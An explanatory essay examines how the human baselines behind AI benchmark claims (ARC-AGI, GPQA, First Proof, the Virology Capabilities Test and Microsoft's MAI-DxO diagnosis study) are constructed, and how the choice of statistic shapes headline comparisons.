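ARC-AGI began in 2019 as a set of puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which ARC Prize defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The puzzles need no specialist knowledge, and ARC Prize reports that humans can solve 100% of those in the newer versions.

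An invented panel shows what that percentage can mean. Five people each try the same ten puzzles.

| Person | Puzzles solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 80% |
| Ben | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% |
| Cleo | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 9 | 60% |
| Dev | 1, 2, 3, 8, 10 | 50% |
| Eva | 1, 2, 5, 9, 10 | 50% |

The average person scores 60% and the best person 80%. Each puzzle was solved by at least two people, so the panel's union, the share of puzzles that at least one member solved, is 100%. A model that solves seven of the ten puzzles scores above the average person, below Ada, and 30 points below "humans". Hiring more people of the same kind would leave the average roughly where it is, while the best score and the union could rise but not fall. With a few hundred people, the union will be close to 100% on almost any test that isn't hopelessly hard for them.

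The original ARC-AGI has human scores at all three levels. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, the "human panel" score of 98% on ARC Prize's leaderboard came from one person. Another person scored 97%, and together they solved every puzzle. A separate group of 1,729 crowd workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles, although 99% of those puzzles were solved by at least one of the ten workers assigned to each.

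In the first ARC-AGI competition, in 2020, the winning program solved 20% of the hidden puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that 49% were solved by at least one entry. A human line that counts every puzzle solved by anyone on a panel should be compared with a combined figure like this, not with the score of one program.

### What "100%" meant on ARC-AGI-2

For the second version of ARC-AGI, Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people in person. Participants got $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. A puzzle stayed in the pool only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts. For puzzles with several test grids, one correct grid was enough.

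So the 100% is a result of the selection. If the participants had been much worse at the puzzles, ARC Prize would have discarded more puzzles and the figure would still be 100%. Some very hard puzzles also pass the rule by luck. If only one person in ten can solve a puzzle, there is still a 26% chance that at least two of ten testers will solve it.

Averages from the same project run from 53% to 75%:

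| Human score on ARC-AGI-2 | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 100% | Puzzles in the final test sets that at least two people solved |
| 75% | Share of attempts that succeeded, averaged over puzzles |
| 66% | Share of attempted test grids that people completed |
| 62% | Share of attempts that succeeded, including those on puzzles that ARC Prize later dropped |
| 60% | The average on ARC Prize's web page, which doesn't specify the set of puzzles |
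| 53% or less | The forum post's estimate for the 120 semi-private puzzles on which ARC Prize scores AI models |

People usually repeat the 60% figure. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, another forum post, attributes it to "typical humans off the street". The lowest figure comes from dividing the roughly 4.8 people who solved the average semi-private puzzle by the about nine or ten who tried it. This estimate is rough because the 4.8 comes from reading a chart. Chollet and colleagues also give the number of people per puzzle as anything from two to ten, and the success rate would be higher if fewer people tried each one.

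In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on the semi-private puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). That is well above every average in the table but below the 100% figure. According to the post on human baselines, nobody is known to have scored 100% on the semi-private set alone.

### ARC-AGI-3: a line made of efficiency

The third version, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid and a few possible actions, but no instructions or stated goal. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) explains in *ARC-AGI-3* that about ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and that a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation again reports that humans can solve 100% of the games.

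ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. These results add up to 145 successes in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who played one game finished it, but only 2 of the 12 who played another did. Motivation may explain some of the failures. Players earned $5 per finished game and had 90 minutes in total, so it made sense to abandon a hard game and try the next. Half the unsuccessful attempts lasted under six minutes, even though players could spend twenty on a game.

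Models don't get a score for finishing games. They get one for finishing them in few moves:

> level score = (h ÷ a)²

Here a is the number of actions the model took and h is the median number among the people who completed that level. If people needed 10 actions, a model that needed 20 gets 25%, and one that needed 100 gets 1%. An unfinished level counts as zero, later levels count for more, and a cap stops one very short solution from dominating the result. The overall score is the average across games.

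Anyone who got stuck on a level no longer counts toward h from that level on, so h covers nearly everybody on the first level but only those who finished the game on the last. If two people finished a game, h for its last level is the action count of the slower one. The human line therefore represents an increasingly select group as a game goes on, and the last levels carry the most weight.

At the launch, ARC Prize compared "humans 100%" with less than 1% for every leading model. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* pointed out that the two figures are not on the same scale, because the human figure is the share of games that somebody could finish and the model figure is squared efficiency. The forum commenter momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, called the comparison "basically p-hacking" (choosing the analysis to get the result), arguing that the metric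 guarantees people a high score and comes with no analysis of how many of them solve a game.

OpenAI later estimated from the public game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the metric used for models, which supports the complaint about the 100% line. The choice between human lines made no difference in March, when a model scoring 0.5% was far below all of them, but it mattered a lot by September.

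### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

In September 2026 OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two record scores for the model on the 55 semi-private games, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

The harnesses differ in what they carry over from one move to the next. A game can take hundreds of moves, and the software sends the model a new request for each one. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, keeps the model's notes but not the reasoning behind them. The Provider Adapter lets a model use its developer's own memory features. With it, Astra's hidden reasoning stays available between requests, and the software condenses a long conversation instead of cutting it off.

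OpenAI had pushed for this. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it complained that the official harness threw away the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra show a larger effect. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% in the Standard harness and 96.7% in the Provider Adapter.

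ARC Prize had a good reason to distrust harnesses. Someone who knows the games can write a strategy into the software, and the score then measures the programmer's ability instead of the model's. In a variant of one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built by Duke University researchers. In a different game it scored 0% both ways. ARC Prize also published a harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. According to ARC Prize, the Provider Adapter contains only general memory features and no game-specific strategies. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* objects that the adapter is proprietary and closed to rival developers. That is a much bigger problem for ranking Astra against other companies' models than for comparing it with people.

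ARC Prize now publishes both scores for different purposes. The Standard score is for comparing models under equal conditions. Many reports ignored this and compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage had made the same comparison.

The Provider Adapter is the better match for a comparison with people, because the people tested could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. Under the Standard harness, Astra lost its reasoning after every move and had to rely on its notes. ARC Prize also used the Provider Adapter for its human comparison. In the run at maximum reasoning effort, which scored 98.6%, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize concluded that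 Astra had "matched and surpassed human parity" by the benchmark's measure of action efficiency.

That claim specifies its attribute, tasks and statistic, and its baseline is harder to beat than the average player. But the conditions were unequal. Only moves in the game count as actions, so Astra could reason at any length between moves without adding to its count, while people were under time pressure. Astra's 99.9% run also cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game before bonuses.

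OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", an accurate description of its 99.9% score. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI because the benchmark's games, it said, have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

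Comparing Astra with an average person on the same games is harder, because OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester is for the public games, while Astra's two scores are for private games that are harder for people too. The average tester would probably score lower on the private games, which would put Astra ahead even at 62.7%. ARC Prize could check this by applying its formula to everyone who tried the 55 semi-private games, including the players who gave up.

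## "PhD-level" and "better than expert virologists": knowledge tests and expert work

ARC Prize designed its games to require no specialist knowledge, but claims that a model is "PhD-level" usually rest on tests that do require it. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), said that o1 "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It also said that the result did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects, only better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve.

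By the following summer, descriptions of models as "PhD-level" no longer named a benchmark. In July 2025 Elon Musk introduced Grok 4, a model from his company xAI, as better than PhD level in every subject, at least on academic questions. A month later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using GPT-5 to talking to a PhD-level expert in anything. It is hard to say who the reference group would be for either description. A physicist with a doctorate is a layman in virology. Since nobody is an expert in everything, no person's score could serve as the human baseline for "an expert in anything".

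### The experts behind GPQA

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) contains 448 questions written by specialists, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which reuses the questions. Each has four options, so guessing would get about 25% right. Other people who had or were working towards a doctorate in the same field got 65% right, or 74% after allowing for clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, although they could search the web and spent over half an hour per question on average.

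Companies usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-expert checkers did not. This rule raises the expert score because it removes every question that either expert missed, and because the remaining questions tend to be easier for experts in general. Suppose any given expert has a 90% chance of correctly answering each of 40 questions and a 50% chance on each of another 60, for an average of 66%. If the builders keep only the questions that two experts both get right, about 32 of the easier questions and 15 of the harder ones remain. Those two experts score 100% on the remaining questions, and a new expert would score about 77%, still well above the original 66%.

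LabIndex, a website that catalogues benchmarks, lists the experts' accuracy on Diamond as 81.3%. The rule as described would give 100%, so the builders probably included some questions that one of the experts had missed. Either way, the builders chose the questions partly by how the experts answered them.

OpenAI avoided this problem by recruiting new experts with PhDs. They scored just under 70%, according to a press report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*, while o1 scored 78%, still below the 81.3%. The recruits are the better comparison, though OpenAI's announcement omits how many there were and what time and aids they had. It reports that o1 scored 93% in physics, 69% in biology and 65% in chemistry, but without the same breakdown for the experts, we can't tell whether o1 was better than the chemists at chemistry.

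These baselines also get mixed up. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA*, a guide to running the test, lists 69.7% as the expert baseline "from the paper", but that number matches the score of OpenAI's recruits, not either of the figures from GPQA's creators. In the guide's December 2025 results, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.9% in 70 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 finished in about two minutes and scored 65.2%, a little below the recruits. It presumably ran with little or no reasoning, so even a claim about a recent model needed to specify the model's configuration.

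The choice of baseline no longer matters for the best models. LabIndex lists several at 93% to 94% in June 2026, and OpenAI reported 96% for GPT-6 Astra that September. The answer key now limits what we can conclude from further gains. LabIndex cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 8% of the questions, or roughly 16, may be invalid. Astra's score means it disagreed with the key on only about eight questions, so if the estimate is right, its answers matched the key on at least half of the invalid ones.

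Leading models beat PhD holders on GPQA Diamond by a wide margin. "PhD-level" suggests something more, because universities award doctorates for original research that examiners accept, usually after years of work. The candidate has to find a question worth asking, choose a method, notice when it is failing, and persuade specialists that the answer is new. GPQA provides the question and four possible answers, one of which is correct. As with the bar exam, someone has to check whether a model with a high score can also do the rest of the work.

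### Handing an agent a research question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of AI agents on AI research itself. The team worked with the researchers behind two papers that were under submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and not yet public. They gave the central question of each paper to an agent, a model that software allows to act on its own over many steps. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing time for experiments and access to the open web. Researchers behind the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

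The agents did all the engineering. They fixed crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed eleven collaborators beforehand, and nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors, which proved too pessimistic.

The research was poor, with one paper scoring 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Both agents started with hypotheses similar to the authors' own first ideas, but dropped them after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When automated reviews found fundamental flaws in the drafts, the agents added caveats and kept the design. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Both papers were also over the page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them unread.

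A rejection alone is little evidence against "PhD-level", because NeurIPS rejects most submissions, including many by people with doctorates. There was also no human comparison under the same conditions, since the original authors had worked on their questions for months and nobody gave an outside researcher the same six days. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers and had their own answer in mind. It is hard to attribute scores of 1 and 2 to that alone, though, and Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews, along with the logs and papers they could make public, so that others could judge. When they repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, the result was similar.

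Other AI-written papers have done better, including one that, according to its developer, was accepted at a major language-processing conference in 2025 with some human help on the manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues give such cases limited weight because a developer can submit many papers and mention only the successes. Their own study covers only two research questions, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since. It is therefore good evidence that high scores on knowledge tests didn't guarantee research ability in mid-2026, but weak evidence about later models.

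### First Proof

Research quality is partly a matter of taste, but experts mostly agree on whether a proof is correct. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published *First Proof*, which contains ten questions from their own mathematical research. They had kept the answers off the internet. Anyone could try the questions, and nobody formally graded the attempts.

The organisers tightened the rules for the next round, which Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe in *First Proof Second Batch*. Mathematicians supplied ten new problems that they had solved but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. The organisers ran every system themselves, with a 24-hour limit and no human help. Thirty specialists graded the anonymised answers, at least two to each, as they would for a journal. In October 2026 they ran a third round, with proofs of up to 12 pages.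 First Proof (2026) gives these results for OpenAI's model on its own and for ProofCouncil, a harness by academics that calls models many times and checks their work:

| System | Solved in June | Cost in June | Solved in October | Cost in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model alone (ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, then GPT-6 Astra) | 5 of 10 | $117 | 7 of 10 | $36 |
| ProofCouncil | 7 of 10 | $3,200 | 9 of 10 | $1,888 |

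The June results also led to the opposite claim, that humans had beaten AI. Husain's article for Gulf News was headlined *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* (2026), but no humans took the test. Every problem came from a mathematician who had already solved it, so the human score was 100% before the test began, much as with the puzzles that ARC Prize kept because somebody had solved them. The organisers had also tried the problems on several models in April, and none of the models had solved any of the ten used in the test. A fair human baseline would come from other mathematicians attempting all ten problems, from computability theory to metric geometry, in 24 hours, and probably very few would solve seven.

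The systems still have weaknesses as mathematicians. In June the referees often found that solutions explained routine steps in meticulous detail but called the hardest step "standard" without proving it. Several answers to one problem reused the phrasing and even the labels of an earlier paper without citing it. Citation has improved since, but in October the referees judged it adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions. First Proof also tests only the part of mathematical research that starts once someone has stated the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good questions and definitions at least as important as proving things, but they have no concrete proposal for measuring it.

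### Proofs that no person had found

In autumn 2026 AI systems went well beyond problems with known answers. On 8 September, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had proved that the equations for fluid flow can break down. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. OpenAI supplied a write-up and a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct but had trouble learning anything from its 166 dense pages.

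On 6 October OpenAI released manuscripts on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had posed to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. That comes to about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems posed. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean proof at that point at 42%, while Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counts 127 problems, or 34%. Nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. Within days OpenAI withdrew three proofs and another 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

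The best-checked and most famous result is a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof as correct a day later. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that, in his own check at the University of Waterloo, all 175,187 files compiled, the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checker found no errors.

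There is still no version that people can read. Rubinstein's 265-page working guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions but proves none of them outright. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the Clay Institute will not consider a prize until a solution has appeared in a qualifying outlet, mathematicians generally accept it, and two years have passed.

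This proof is far stronger evidence of mathematical ability than any GPQA score. A person who proved the Riemann Hypothesis would rank among the great mathematicians, and critics can no longer say that language models only do well on exam questions. NDTV (2026) reported that Musk took the proof as the arrival of superintelligence, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun mocked the idea. The proof is harder to use as a comparison between Claude and mathematicians. Alpöge has said that he steered the work towards a promising approach and that Claude far outpaced him near the end. The result therefore came from Claude and an expert working together for months, at a cost that is hard to guess. Lean can certify the theorem, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that novelty, significance and the human contribution all need separate evidence.

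In his lecture *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Terence Tao makes the deliberately vague conjecture that some AI tools will soon accomplish some research tasks in some fields, at some expense and under some supervision, with some success rate and some level of quality. Each "some" leaves a criterion unspecified, and people who argue about whether AI can do research mathematics may disagree only because they have filled in these criteria differently.

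*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents Epoch AI's benchmark of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the list in advance and gave five AI systems the same harness, $300 per problem and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the others solved none. They argue that announced breakthroughs leave out the number of problems attempted, because companies publicise successes and keep quiet about failures. OpenAI's October release did include that number, though Hindustan Times notes that the company didn't disclose which problems the model had failed to solve.

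A score of 3% is better than it sounds, because no mathematician had solved any of the 68 problems before. Whoever picks the problems sets the human score in advance, at 0% for a list of open problems and at 100% for First Proof. Both tests are useful for comparing AI systems with each other or over time, but they don't measure how often a working mathematician would succeed with the same problems, budget and deadline.

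### A test for virologists and a trial with novices

A well-known claim in biology is that AI models are better than expert virologists, though an experiment seems to contradict it. The claim comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025 and on which OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of the expert virologists. The test is closer to practical work than GPQA. Virologists wrote and reviewed its questions, which cover laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which reports results for a newer model, 172 of the 279 questions require images. Experts averaged 21.1% on the text-only part.

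Like GPT-4's bar exam percentile, the 94% depends on who took the test, though here the test-takers were at least virologists. The experts' low average matters more. A model that got 40% of the text questions right would nearly double the experts' score on them and still get most of them wrong. "Better than expert virologists" therefore describes rank and doesn't show that the answers are reliable. The test also doesn't cover carrying out an experiment. The Beam report describes it as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

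Policymakers worry about that ability, and especially about whether a model could help someone with no training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a physical laboratory in the summer of 2025. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. Everyone had eight weeks to work through five tasks without human guidance. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did in the group with language models and 5 of 76 (6.6%) did in the internet-only group.

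o3 was among the models that the participants could use, so the model that had outscored 94% of the virologists was available to people who then did no better than the internet group. The two results are compatible because hardly any part of the comparison is the same:

| | Virology Capabilities Test | Trial by Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who was tested | A model | Novices who could consult models |
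| Reference group | Expert virologists | Novices with the internet only |
| Tasks | Written questions by experts | Laboratory work over eight weeks |
| Result | Share of questions answered correctly | Share of people who finished the core tasks |

A model can answer an expert's question correctly and still be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask or can't spot a wrong reply. Hong and colleagues found some signs of this. Forty per cent of the group with models never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show the hand movements. The models also frequently gave wrong technical details on one of the core tasks. But people who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check, so lack of effort with the models doesn't obviously explain the result.

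The trial's main result is too imprecise to show whether the models helped. The number of people who succeeded on the main outcome differed by only one between the groups. The ratio of the model group's success rate to the internet group's was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Given the internet group's rate of 6.6%, that interval implies a rate between about 1.6% and about 17% for the model group, so the models could have greatly lowered or greatly raised the success rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%. With rates as low as those they found, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

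Participants with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group. They also got further through almost every stage that the researchers tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated the benefit on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is more informative than the main outcome, but its range still includes no effect.

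The trial ended in August 2025, and participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues advise against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because models, the tools around them and people's skill in using them keep changing. An official judging the risk from a model released in late 2026 can't be much reassured by the 5.2%, and can't infer from the 94% that a novice would succeed.

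## "Four times more accurate than doctors"

The claim that a model beats 94% of expert virologists gives a rank, whereas Microsoft claimed a multiple in June 2025. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) announced that the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO, had correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of difficult published cases, "a rate more than four times higher than a group of experienced physicians". Fortune (2025) shortened this to "four times as accurately as physicians". Readers can find most of what the headline leaves out in the long technical paper that accompanied the announcement.

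### How the test works

The cases come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which regularly publishes the story of one hospital patient from first complaint to final diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 consecutive cases from 2017 to 2025 into an interactive test, the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark. The doctor or program taking it starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis. One case begins with a 52-year-old man in Argentina who has a fever, too little oxygen in his blood and cloudy patches on his lung scans.

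A language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, has the whole case file and releases a finding only when the test-taker asks for it. Test-takers have to name a specific test, so "blood work" is too vague. If they order a test that the published case doesn't include, the model makes up a plausible result, because a reply of "not available" would reveal that they were on the wrong track. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the model's replies flagged eight as potentially problematic and concluded that none of them had leaked the diagnosis.

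Another OpenAI model, o3, grades the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale. A 5 means the same disease or a more specific version of it. A 4 means a secondary detail is missing or slightly wrong but treatment would stay largely the same. A 3 means the diagnosis is in the right general category but has an error that would change the patient's work-up or prognosis. Only 4 and 5 count as correct.

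The best version of MAI-DxO also ran on o3, so the model was grading its own answers. To check the grades, Microsoft's physicians regraded 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 of the doctors'. They disagreed with o3 on five of the 112, and thought it had been too strict on four of those. Biased grading therefore can't explain a gap as large as the one Microsoft reported.

The test also estimates costs, to discourage test-takers from ordering everything. A round of questions counts as a $300 visit, and the prices of medical tests come from a large American health system's 2023 price list.

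MAI-DxO is a harness that makes one model play five doctors. One ranks the possible diagnoses, and the others choose tests, argue against the leading diagnosis, object to poor-value tests and check the panel's work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the harness, o3 settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered tests including a brain scan, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The simulated panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

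| Test-taker | Correct diagnoses | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| MAI-DxO, one panel, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO at a lower-cost setting | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| o3 with a short prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| GPT-4o with a short prompt | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |

King and Nori wrote that MAI-DxO was both more accurate and cheaper than the doctors. That is true at the setting that scored 79.9%, four times the doctors' accuracy, but the setting that scored 85.5% cost 2.4 times as much as the doctors did. Much of the advantage in accuracy came from OpenAI's model, o3, which the table shows was already 3.9 times as accurate as the doctors with a short prompt and no panel.

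### Twenty-one doctors and 56 cases

The doctors practised in the United States or Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen were primary care physicians and four were hospital generalists; none were specialists. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information, and asked them to complete as many cases as they could during the study. The doctors typed their questions and test orders into a chat window and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case.

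The two headline figures come from different sets of cases. MAI-DxO's 85.5% covers all 304 cases, but the doctors worked only on the 56 most recent, which Microsoft had kept hidden from its developers. Each doctor completed 36 of these on average, for a total of 764 diagnoses. King and Nori write in their announcement that the doctors achieved 20% "on the same tasks", which hides this difference.

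It makes little difference. On those 56 cases alone, MAI-DxO with one panel and no budget got 47 right, or 83.9%, according to an appendix to the paper. That is 4.2 times the doctors' average. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 72% to 91%, but even 72% is 3.6 times the doctors' average. Most of the 56 cases also appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models can't simply have memorised those.

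The choice of doctor makes a bigger difference. The best of the 21 scored 41%, about half of what MAI-DxO scored on the hidden cases. MAI-DxO's 85.5% came from several simulated panels working separately and a further panel that chose the final answer, while the doctors' 19.9% is an average of individuals working alone. The human scores on several SuperGLUE tasks came from combined answers, but nobody combined the answers of Microsoft's 21 doctors.

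### Four ways to state the gap

Write *a* for the system's share of correct diagnoses and *d* for the doctors'. With *a* = 0.855 and *d* = 0.20, four common statistics give:

| Statistic | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of successes | a ÷ d | 4.3 |
| Ratio of errors | (1 − d) ÷ (1 − a) | 5.5 |
| Odds ratio | [a ÷ (1 − a)] ÷ [d ÷ (1 − d)] | about 24 |
| Difference | a − d | 65.5 points |

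The odds ratio is so large because it is the product of the first two ratios. All four figures are correct. Microsoft could have claimed that doctors make "more than five times as many errors", but it chose the smallest of the three ratios. As with any count of correct answers, though, "four times" compares scores on these cases, not diagnostic skill.

The trouble with the ratio of successes is that it can be large only when the cases are hard enough for doctors to score badly. No system can score above 100%, so the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the doctors' score. The doctors scored 20%, so the ratio could have been as high as five. If they had scored 50%, even a perfect system would have been only twice as accurate, and no company could have advertised "four times".

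Which of two gaps is larger can depend on the statistic used. Suppose that on some routine condition doctors are right 90% of the time and a program 99%. The program is 1.1 times as accurate as the doctors, far below the 4.3 in Microsoft's test. But the doctors make ten times as many errors as the program, compared with 5.5 times as many in Microsoft's test. In absolute terms, the program gets 9 more patients in every 100 right, compared with 65 or 66 more in Microsoft's test.

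The odds ratio may avoid this problem, since in the Rasch model it stays the same for two test-takers on easy and hard questions alike. If MAI-DxO kept its odds ratio of 24 on cases that doctors get right half the time, it would score 96%, or 1.9 times the doctors' accuracy. On cases that doctors get right 90% of the time, it would score 99.5%, or 1.1 times their accuracy. So the headline multiple could fall from 4.3 to 1.1 without any change in the system's advantage as the Rasch model defines it. Testing whether that advantage really stays constant requires data, some of which Microsoft later collected.

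### Generalists without books

Critics objected mainly to how the doctors had to work. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, complained that the artificial test conditions left out the complexity of clinical practice, and noted that doctors had restricted access to resources such as textbooks. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* asked whether the system was good at "finding zebras, not recognising horses", meaning rare conditions rather than common ones.

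Nori and colleagues concede most of the facts. They banned search engines because the cases are online, where a doctor could have looked up the answers, and because some search engines now show AI-written summaries. King and Nori add that the ban allowed "a fair comparison to raw human performance". Preventing doctors from looking up the answers is a good reason, but it justifies blocking the journal's website more than taking away every reference work. The fair-comparison argument has the same open-book problem as GPT-4's bar exam, because the test counts a model's training text as part of the model but a doctor's reference books as outside help.

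Nori and colleagues defend the choice of generalists by pointing out that the cases range across all of medicine, which no single doctor can master. A kidney specialist would do well on the kidney cases and probably badly on many of the others. The researchers ask whether such a system should be compared with an individual doctor or a whole hospital team. That is a fair question, but it also means that the test measured how poorly one person does work that hospitals divide among several. Doctors in the test had to name the disease themselves, whereas a primary care doctor who suspects an unusual cancer sends the patient to an oncologist, and nobody counts the referral as a wrong diagnosis.

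The comparison is more realistic for clinics where there is nobody to refer to, and Nori and colleagues mention that the system might help most in remote and poorly resourced settings. Even there, a doctor with a phone can usually look things up.

They acknowledge that they can't yet answer the objection that the journal picks its cases for difficulty and teaching value. None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the test can't measure false alarms, and a system is barely penalized for a tendency to suspect rare diseases. In a family practice, where most headaches have no serious cause, the same tendency could send many people for scans and biopsies they don't need.

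### The 2026 version of the test

On 22 October 2026, *Science* published a peer-reviewed version of the study that dealt with two of these objections. Some of the doctors could now consult reference materials, and Microsoft added 325 records of emergency patients admitted to a hospital. MAI-DxO, now running on GPT-5, scored 83.2% on the journal cases and 80.3% on the emergency ones. Generalist doctors with reference materials scored 36.1% and 46.8%.

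News outlets reported the results as different multiples. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, described the system as more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) kept the earlier figure of four times, which was still possible because doctors without reference materials scored 22%, and 83 divided by 22 is 3.8.

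| Comparison | Scores | Ratio of successes | Ratio of errors | Odds ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, journal cases, no references | 85.5% and 20% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 24 | 65.5 points |
| 2026, journal cases, no references | 83.2% and 22% | 3.8 | 4.6 | 18 | 61 points |
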